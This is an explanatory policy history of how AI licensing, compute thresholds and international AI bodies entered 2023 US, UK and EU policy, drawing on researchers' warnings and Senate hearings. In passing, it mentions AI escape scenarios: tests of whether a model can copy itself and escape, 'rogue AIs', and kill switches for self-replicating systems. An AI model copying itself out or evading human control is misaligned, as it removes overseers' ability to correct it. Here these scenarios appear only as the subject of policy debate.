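# How AI Licensing, Compute Thresholds and International AI Bodies Entered Mainstream Policy in 2023

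## What changed in 2023, and what it means to ask why

In 2023 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union began to treat the most capable AI models as something to regulate in their own right. Before then, official policy had hardly addressed these frontier models, which were general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It had dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and medical care.

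In 2023, three proposals moved from specialist papers into mainstream politics. Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission before training or releasing a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which legal duties apply, so a government can regulate the developers of a few very large models and leave others alone. International AI bodies would assess or oversee advanced AI across borders, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

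### Late 2022 and December 2023 compared

In October 2022 the White House's main statement on AI was about civil rights. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) announced five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice when an automated system is in use, and access to a human alternative. Its examples were fathers wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition and older people who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed. Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quotes the disclaimer on the first page of the White House document, that it "is non-binding and does not constitute US government policy". A year later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directs the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government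 on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but does not require them to get its permission.

Britain proposed an even lighter approach in July 2022. In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) proposed non-statutory principles for existing regulators to apply, and asked them to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The government said it should regulate the use of AI, not the technology. By the end of 2023, the same governing party had hosted an international summit on catastrophic risks from AI and founded an AI Safety Institute, with £100 million, to test frontier models, though Prime Minister Rishi Sunak still declined to legislate (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

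In the EU, the change is visible in successive versions of the AI Act. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, settled its position on the bill on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), covers general-purpose AI, but says that a later implementing act would specify how the rules for high-risk systems should apply to it, after a consultation and an impact assessment. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* describes a stricter regime for "high impact" foundation models in the provisional deal of December 2023. (Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.) Negotiators initially set the threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, which only a handful of models then exceeded.

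The AI policies of 2023 overlapped with earlier ones. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, so officials were already thinking of computing power as something a government could control. Britain's 2021 AI strategy had a section near the end on catastrophic risks. The 2023 US executive order kept the older concerns, with long passages on discrimination, privacy and workers. Governments still worried about how AI was used, but they now also treated the model itself as something to regulate.

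### Timeline

Ritchie and colleagues cover most of these events in their history.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- 6 December 2022: EU governments agree their joint position on the AI Act.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
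- March 2023: A UK white paper calls specific regulation of foundation models "premature".
- 16 May 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licensing to a US Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, which ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2023: Sunak announces an AI safety summit.
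- June 2023: The European Parliament adds duties for general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act.
- 21 July 2023: Seven US companies make voluntary safety pledges to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue a declaration with 29 signatories, China and the United States among them.
- 9 December 2023: EU negotiators announce a provisional deal on the AI Act.

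The order of events settles very little. Each warning came shortly before some government act, but also shortly after some product launch.

### The Overton window and four stages of a proposal

People often say that the Overton window shifted in 2023, meaning the range of policies that a mainstream politician can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, who held that politicians mostly choose from this range while events and campaigners change it.

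A proposal can "enter mainstream policy" in several senses, and much disagreement about 2023 comes from people having different ones in mind. People can discuss it, as the Conservative MP Damian Collins did when he cited the pause letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Ministers or legislators can endorse it. A government can adopt it by signing an order, passing a bill or agreeing a text. It can also become binding, so that a company that ignores it breaks a rule.

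A policy can reach one of these stages without reaching the next. Some US senators endorsed licensing in 2023, but Congress never adopted it. Governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration, but it imposed no obligations on companies. The executive order adopted the reporting requirement in October 2023 but gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose it, so it was not yet in effect. EU legislators reached their deal in December 2023 and passed the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) divides the process differently, into agenda-setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation, and warns that the later steps can distort a policy or even turn it against its original purpose.

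Proposals can also lose government support. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 a new order forbade federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. It also sets up a category of "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The executive branch therefore ruled out licensing but still treats frontier models as needing special attention.

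### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of how proposals get past the stage of discussion, based on a study of the US federal government. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) sets out his theory and applies it to AI. Kingdon studied agenda-setting, the process by which some problems and solutions get officials' attention and others do not. He described it as three streams that run partly independently of one another.

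In the problem stream, people come to see some condition of society as a problem that government ought to act on. This can happen because of statistics, feedback from existing programmes or a "focusing event", which is something sudden and visible such as a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists who are often little known to the public work on solutions, sometimes for years, and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or out of line with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A policy window opens when the three streams come together. The window tends to be short, and somebody has to use it. Kingdon called the people who do so, by attaching a ready solution to a newly urgent problem, policy entrepreneurs.

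AI in 2023 fits this rather well, because solutions had been proposed before politicians recognised a problem. In 2019, Perry and Uuk listed proposals for a moratorium on research into human-level AI (from 2000), a treaty (2013) and an international forum to set standards (2018). Schiff found much general language about ethics in 63 strategic AI documents that the US government curated between 2016 and 2020, but the events and statistics cited in them were overwhelmingly about economic gain and competition with other countries. Then ChatGPT was released, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users.

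The theory fits several stories equally well. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes organisations concerned with frontier AI that saw a window open when ChatGPT came out and worked hard to use it. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also treat ChatGPT as a focusing event, but in their account the large technology companies exploit it, with influence in every stream at once. An investigator can use Kingdon's scheme to decide where to look, but not to determine how much each influence mattered.

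### The candidate causes

Six explanations recur in accounts of 2023.

- Researchers' warnings. Prominent scientists put their names to the pause letter and the extinction statement, and politicians responded. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a frame of threat to humanity.
- ChatGPT and GPT-4. Officials and voters could try the technology for themselves, and might have wanted rules whatever any scientist said.
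- Company lobbying. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Critics add that large companies can bear the cost of strict rules more easily than their smaller rivals.
- Funded policy networks. Philanthropic money paid for research groups that had drafted proposals before politicians asked for any. Ritchie and colleagues write from one such group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is a reason to read their history as partly a participant's account.
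- Rivalry between states. Washington wanted to stay ahead of China, and London wanted a global role after Brexit. This cause can work in both directions, since fear of falling behind is also a standard argument against regulation.
- Regret over social media. Legislators who believed they had acted too late on the harms of social media did not want to repeat the mistake.

These causes are hard to separate because several of them involve the same people and the same weeks. Verdict (2023) described Sunak's turn towards AI regulation in June 2023 as a "hasty reversal" that followed G7 discussions and the extinction statement. It also mentioned his meeting with the three chief executives, who had signed the statement themselves. Their signatures could easily have been both a warning and a form of lobbying.

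ChatGPT may also have been a common cause, an event that produces two others and can make one look like the cause of the other. Its release may have alarmed researchers and politicians separately. Researchers can draft a letter faster than a government can draft an order, so the letter would have come first and the order would have seemed to result from it, even if the letter had no effect. The pause letter defined its request by reference to GPT-4, so at least that warning was partly a response to the products.

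### Why "how much" may have no single answer

Even if we knew exactly what each cause did, a difficulty would remain. As an invented example, suppose support for strong AI rules can be measured from 0 to 100 and only two causes matter.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 10 | 25 |
| With warnings | 12 | 60 |

With both ChatGPT and the warnings present, support rises 50 points, from 10 to 60. Without ChatGPT, the warnings add 2 points, because few people listen to alarms about a technology they have never seen. With ChatGPT, they add 35. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect of the warnings under different conditions.

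One way to divide the credit is to average each cause's effect over the two orders in which the causes could arrive. If the warnings come first, they add 2 points and ChatGPT then adds 48. If ChatGPT comes first, it adds 15 and the warnings then add 35. The averages are 18.5 for the warnings and 31.5 for ChatGPT, which sum to the full 50. Economists call each average a Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The method is a fair way to split a bill, but 18.5 is not the effect of the warnings in any world in the table. The effects of the two causes acting alone total 17 points. The other 33 arise only when both causes are present, and the method splits them equally between the two.

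Lawyers and historians more often ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the supposed cause. Without the warnings, support falls from 60 to 25, so they account for 70 per cent of the rise. Without ChatGPT, support falls to 12, so ChatGPT accounts for 96 per cent. It is not an error that these shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, and an advocate for either cause can accurately cite a large figure.

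The common cause makes credit even harder to assign. If the researchers would have kept quiet without ChatGPT, removing ChatGPT also removes their warnings, and support drops to 10. ChatGPT then gets credit for the whole rise, including the 35 points that came through the warnings.

The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared after ChatGPT's release, so the most important comparison for judging the warnings of 2023 is between 25 and 60. The 60 represents what governments actually did, which is on the public record. The 25 represents what they would have done if ChatGPT had been in wide use but the researchers had stayed silent. Nobody observed that situation, so any estimate of it has to come from indirect evidence. The effect of the warnings could also differ by proposal and by stage. For example, a letter might do a great deal to get licensing discussed and nothing to get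 it enacted.

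## The researchers' warnings: what they asked for and what prompted them

In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and people close to them issued a series of public warnings. The best known are the pause letter, an essay in the *Financial Times*, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, several posts by Yoshua Bengio, and the extinction statement. Hinton's and Bengio's views carried particular weight because the two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Only some of the texts contained policy proposals, and many signatories were not researchers, although the texts are often called "the researchers' warnings".

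### The pause letter and Hogarth's essay

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the number had reached 27,565 by 5 May. A few early signatures were fake because somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check names.

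The signatories called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Most coverage stopped there, but the letter also has a list of things that AI developers and policymakers should set up together:

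- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

None of these comes with a number or a named agency. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), dated 31 March, added some detail in response to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not suggest a figure. The letter itself quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that developers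 might at some point need independent review before training, and might agree to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories answered that this point had come.

Three weeks later the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), an essay by an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, but his own advice was more practical. He said officials should hold hearings and question the heads of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself. Officials should also demand a full record of the security problems that companies had found in testing, and let independent experts cross-examine them.

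Hogarth also said governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to hardware. The major labs were waiting for new chips, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. In the longer run he wanted to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. In a thought experiment he called the Island, experts would build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility. Building it anywhere else would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the system was provably safe.

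### From Hinton's departure to the extinction statement

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because, he said, he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he was still a Google employee. He added on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly. His warning was forceful but had almost no policy content. He told the newspaper that companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it. Two days later he told a conference, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He thought that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries competed.

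Bengio's demands became more specific between April and June. In April, his *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explained why he had signed the pause letter and asked for more transparency and oversight, public money for socially useful AI, and international treaties like those that govern nuclear weapons. On 22 May, his *How Rogue AIs may Arise* proposed using national law and international agreement to ban systems that are more capable than GPT-4 and can act autonomously. On 24 June, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* named licensing, reporting requirements, auditing and capability tests as policies suited to any dangerous technology. It also argued that international organisations that serve no single company or country should develop the most powerful systems.

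The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its full text is one sentence, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by that day. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, deliberately left out policies. He told Roose (2023) of the *New York Times*, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. A short sentence could unite people who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies.

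The statement was meant to change what people believed about each other's views. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it wanted to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that most researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, but each expects the others to laugh. They all keep quiet, and the silence confirms what each of them expected. A public list of names would help more than a private survey, because nobody could be sure that colleagues had seen the survey's results. Hendrycks described the same problem, saying that many experts "were sort of silently speaking among each other", according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. The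 list could also affect politicians. A minister who talked about extinction risked ridicule in 2022, but by June 2023 could point to the list in response. If this worked, the statement would make more policies politically acceptable to discuss, even though it proposed none.

### Scientists, company chiefs and their critics

The centre announced the statement as a warning from "top AI scientists", but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it too. Its website now sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which does not separate academics from company staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are listed as AI scientists. Of the first 50 names, 30 are labelled as scientists, and more than a third of those 30 are affiliated with a company that builds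 AI. This is partly because of how the organisers collected names. They began with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and the statement then reached the big labs, where, as Roose reports, employees also signed. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind in *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023).

The pause letter attracted a different group of prominent signatories, including Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Three DeepMind researchers signed it, but none of the three chief executives who signed the extinction statement in May did. They had an obvious reason to sign only the statement, which required nothing specific of them, whereas the letter would have set their companies' work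 back six months. Their signatures on the statement are still some evidence of sincere worry, since companies rarely describe their own products as a danger to humanity. But they are weaker evidence than Hinton's resignation, and the executives were lobbying on the same subject that month. Because scientists and executives signed the statement together, its effect on policy can't all be credited to the scientists.

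Critics attacked the warnings from the start, including some who worked on the harms of AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, answered the pause letter by calling existentially dangerous AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. According to Hogarth's summary, the institute wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The dispute was awkward for the organisers because their letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru co-wrote. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, mocked the letter on Twitter.

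The signatories answered the charge of distraction by saying that people can work on both kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and effects on workers among its concerns and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act. Bengio, who had worked for years on the social effects of AI, conceded more to the critics. In April he wrote that harms to people alive today are "much more tangible" and that he did not share many of the views published under the name of longtermism (roughly, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions). In June he argued for one regulatory framework, based on human rights, for all the harms. These replies show that the two concerns are compatible, but not that the public and legislators have enough attention for both, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

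The signatories had less of an answer to the charge of free publicity. The institute replied that AI systems really were becoming general and competitive with humans, and that the companies themselves would probably like a pause if their rivals stopped too. That may be right, but a company can profit from a true statement about how powerful its product is. Bengio himself suspected that many people in the companies hoped for rules that would level the playing field, because ChatGPT had given the less cautious firms an advantage. (The stronger charge, that large companies wanted rules to keep out small ones, belongs to the dispute over licensing.)

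### Which later policies appear in the warnings

| Later policy | Closest proposal in the warnings | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (US executive order) | Tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power (pause letter); a compute threshold for the pause (the institute's FAQs) | The figure, and what a company must report |
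| Licensing, which some senators endorsed | Certification (pause letter); licensing by name (Bengio, June) | Who grants a licence, and at what stage |
| An international summit, and Britain's AI Safety Institute | A CERN-like organisation (Hogarth); treaties (Bengio); independent audits (pause letter) | A public body that tests models but does not build them |
| Work on labelling synthetic content (US executive order) | Watermarks and provenance (pause letter) | Technical standards |

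The extinction statement contained none of this. The pause letter and Hogarth's essay outlined much of it, but a legislator would have had to look elsewhere for anything specific enough to put in a bill.

Altman recommended licensing to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, more than five weeks before Bengio used the word in his FAQ. The pause letter's "certification" is a related idea, but unlike a licence, it can be voluntary. In the week before the extinction statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also proposed an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hogarth's CERN-style organisation would build AI systems rather than inspect them. Specialists had written about these ideas for years, but it was a company, OpenAI, that put two of the best-known versions before the public that May.

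Even a close match does not prove that officials took the idea from the letter. American officials had been treating computing power as something to control since the chip restrictions of October 2022. Later warnings had little time to influence policy. On 24 October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts called on companies and governments to take action, including spending a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*). The drafting of President Biden's executive order must have been nearly over by then, since he signed it six days later.

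No government imposed a pause and no leading company announced one, so the letter failed in its main demand. Bengio had expected this. He wrote in April that there was little hope of persuading the companies, but that it was worth putting the issue "on more radar screens". The letter could do that even if everyone rejected the pause. The Future of Life Institute claimed an early success of this kind, writing that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on AI ethics. But UNESCO already had its ethical principles, so at most the letter gave it an occasion to promote them.

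### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

In August 2023, Bengio published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a long account of his change of mind. In it he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that we may lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

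When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed and concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was the main thing missing. He suspected that its developers had achieved this mostly with more computing power and data. He had also spent over two years on his own method for closing that gap, so he had reason to think that somebody might soon close it. His estimate of the time to superhuman AI fell from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

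Bengio gave this account in retrospect, when he was already campaigning, and he may have tidied up the story of how he changed his mind. Time describes a "visceral" reaction when he first encountered ChatGPT, whereas Bengio describes first looking for faults and then growing more concerned over the winter and spring. The versions agree about the cause, though. He had already written in April that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his opinion.

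Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off or more, and that he changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. He was impressed by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. He was also persuaded by an argument about hardware. Many copies of a digital model can run at once, and each can pass whatever it learns to all the others, whereas people have to teach each other slowly through language. Neither reason depends on a chatbot that the public could use, although Sorensen mentions ChatGPT alongside PaLM in summarising his explanation. ChatGPT's popularity mattered to him for a different reason,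 which was that he thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google had to race to compete.

Even without ChatGPT, Hinton might well have become alarmed, since he worked at a company that had its own large models. Bengio probably would not have, or at least not in 2023. Hogarth had been growing concerned for years, but his fear began at a dinner in February where the guests discussed ChatGPT and the billions of dollars being invested in AI.

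### A common cause and a link in a chain

These accounts support the suspicion that ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted both the warnings and the policies, though Hinton is a partial exception. The pause letter supports it too, since it cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the institute consulted Bengio while drafting it. So the fact that the warnings came first is very weak evidence that they caused the policies.

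The researchers may still have influenced governments even if ChatGPT prompted their warnings. ChatGPT may have affected governments directly, through officials who tried it, and also indirectly, by alarming scientists who then alarmed officials. Statisticians call the scientists in the second route a mediator. Their contribution is whatever effect would have been lost had they kept silent, which depends on whether officials were already alarmed.

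There are reasons to think the researchers could have stayed silent. Bengio wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that recent advances had led all three Turing Award winners to shorten their estimates of when AI would reach human level. Two of them warned the public, while LeCun mocked the warnings. Hinton could have retired quietly at 75. Hendrycks believed that many experts had kept their fears private until somebody organised them. The releases may have made the warnings likely, but people still had to decide to issue them.

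But they did not decide independently. Bengio helped with the pause letter, Hinton commented on a draft of Bengio's post about rogue AI, Bengio borrowed Hinton's argument about digital copying, and both were early signatories of the extinction statement. An official who heard from all of them in May was hearing from one small circle several times. That may have made the message more persuasive, but the warnings should not count as separate evidence about the danger or their own effect.

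The warnings are better traced by their content than by their dates. People could learn from an evening with ChatGPT that a machine can write a passable essay, but not that governments should track large computing clusters or that two of the field's founders put AI in the same class as nuclear war. Politicians who repeated these points had heard or read them somewhere. Sometimes they named the source, as Damian Collins did when he cited the pause letter in the House of Commons. When they did not, the source could equally have been a chief executive who had signed the extinction statement or a policy researcher who had been making the argument since 2019.

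## Licensing of AI models in the US Senate

The best-known political supporters of licensing were in the US Senate. Between May and September 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard company executives and scientists argue for licensing, and the subcommittee's chairman and senior Republican included it in a joint plan for legislation. The hearing transcripts are useful evidence of why the senators supported it, because they record the reasons the senators gave at the time.

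### How a licence would work

Under ordinary product law, a company can sell a product without prior approval, and the state steps in if somebody gets hurt. A licence requirement makes the developer wait until an official is satisfied that the model is safe enough.

Sam Altman gave the subcommittee a fairly complete outline on 16 May 2023, though in pieces and in answer to different senators, as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. A company would meet the steps in this order:

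1. The developer checks whether its model is above a legal threshold. Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.
2. If it is, the developer applies to a new federal agency.
3. The model has to pass specific safety tests. One of his examples was whether it can copy itself and escape.
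4. Independent experts audit the results.
5. The agency grants or refuses the licence, and can take it away later.

His opening statement mentioned licences for both "development and release". Before training, an agency has no model to test, so it can only judge the company's plans and security. If the agency waits until just before release, it can test the model, but somebody could steal the model or the company could use it internally before then.

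Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who testified beside Altman, wanted a check before release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new medicines. A developer would make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it before the product reached something like 100 million people. In July, Yoshua Bengio asked for licences for "people and organizations", which is closer to how American states license doctors.

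All these versions of licensing depend on tests that work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the subcommittee in July that the science of testing AI systems was at a very early stage, and that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely. An agency with poor tests could delay safe models and approve dangerous ones.

Two American lawyers had proposed similar schemes before OpenAI built its first GPT model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while anyone who sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm it caused even if they had not been negligent. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt went further and argued that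 companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain classes of algorithm. Altman's proposal was much closer to Tutt's, because both would let the agency block a system.

### The hearing of 16 May

Senators were holding hearings on AI before any of the well-known warnings of 2023. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* records one held on 8 March, two weeks before the date on the pause letter. The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing in May was attended by 13 senators, including four from outside the subcommittee, according to its official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

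Altman and Marcus both asked for a new agency, but the third witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not. She wanted "precision regulation", with rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and she thought existing regulators could enforce them. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on whether the most powerful tools should need a licence, she said some potentially should. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine needing a specialised agency.

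Only two of the 13 senators clearly backed licences. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and wanted an agency that could take a company's licence away. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, repeated the comparison and said he had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency". Booker and Dick Durbin, also Democrats, spoke in favour of an agency without committing to licences, and Chris Coons complained that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers.

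Other senators had doubts. Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, and Altman replied that he meant future systems, not those of 2023. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, suggested that Congress might be eager to regulate AI without understanding it. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let people who had been harmed sue. The remaining four senators asked mostly about other subjects, including songwriters' rights, elections, minority languages and children.

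Senators most often cited social media as their reason for acting. Blumenthal said that avoiding the mistakes Congress had made there was "precisely the reason we are here today". Coons said the country must not be as late with generative AI. Welch's proposed agency was originally a response to social media. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House the year before and was about to reintroduce it. In Kingdon's terms, he was attaching an existing solution to a new problem.

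Hawley came closest to explaining what had made the hearing possible. A year earlier, he said, "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". He credited the public's discovery of the technology rather than warnings about it.

### What the senators mentioned, and how often

In the transcript Hendrix published, nine of the 13 senators use the phrase "social media", about 25 times in total. Only four mention ChatGPT, and Blumenthal accounts for ten of the roughly 17 mentions. He opened the hearing with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The pause letter came up in a single exchange near the end, and nobody named Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google about two weeks earlier.

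Hawley raised the letter calling for a pause by asking the witnesses whether its signatories were right. Marcus, a signatory, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and had signed to draw attention to the problem. Altman said that companies should stop when safety standards require it rather than on a fixed schedule. Blumenthal compared a pause to sticking one's head in the sand, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Altman had proposed licences in his opening statement, long before anyone at the hearing mentioned a pause. No senator said that the letter had made licences more attractive, though it may have made them look moderate by comparison.

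These numbers are good evidence that regret over social media was widely shared, because senators of both parties brought it up without prompting. They are much weaker evidence of what influenced the hearing. Social media was already the committee's regular business, and Durbin noted that it had approved four bills on online child abuse the week before. Many of the references to ChatGPT are jokes or demonstrations. A warning can also affect a hearing without anyone mentioning it, through the choice of witnesses or what senators read beforehand. One of the three witnesses had signed the pause letter, and Blumenthal entered into the record a Future of Life Institute memorandum dated the previous day.

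The dates are firmer evidence than the word counts. The extinction statement came out two weeks after the hearing, so it cannot have led Graham or Welch to support licences.

### The hearing of 25 July

All three witnesses at the July hearing, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei, had signed the extinction statement. A later volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, shows that only five senators attended. Many members were still flying back to Washington that Tuesday afternoon, so the smaller turnout does not prove that the scientists interested senators less than Altman did.

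Bengio asked for independent audits and for licences with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He also wanted government recalls of systems that broke the rules, and a kill switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. Amodei did not use the word "licence" in his opening statement, but he said new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all", which would amount to licensing their release.

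Amodei's argument was also the most specific. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Some steps require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that the models of the time could supply some of it, but not reliably. He expected a substantial risk of models supplying all of it within two to three years.

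The senators' opening statements had changed since May, as a count of three terms suggests.

| Term in senators' opening statements | 16 May | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| "social media" | 4 | 4 |
| "ChatGPT" | 7 | 1 |
| "extinction" | 0 | 2 |

Blumenthal made both mentions of extinction, so the table mostly shows a considerable change in his views. In May he quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In July he spoke of human extinction as a danger that many experts had raised. He said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", and the first rule he proposed was a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development.

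This is the best evidence in the hearings that the researchers' warnings affected a senator's position. He did not name the extinction statement, but his reference to experts beyond the three witnesses fits it well. He also gave other reasons, saying that people in Connecticut and around the country had repeatedly told him AI was "scary" and that his voice clone had frightened many who heard it. Four days earlier, companies had made voluntary pledges to the White House that he considered vague and unenforceable. He had also known of Altman's proposal since May.

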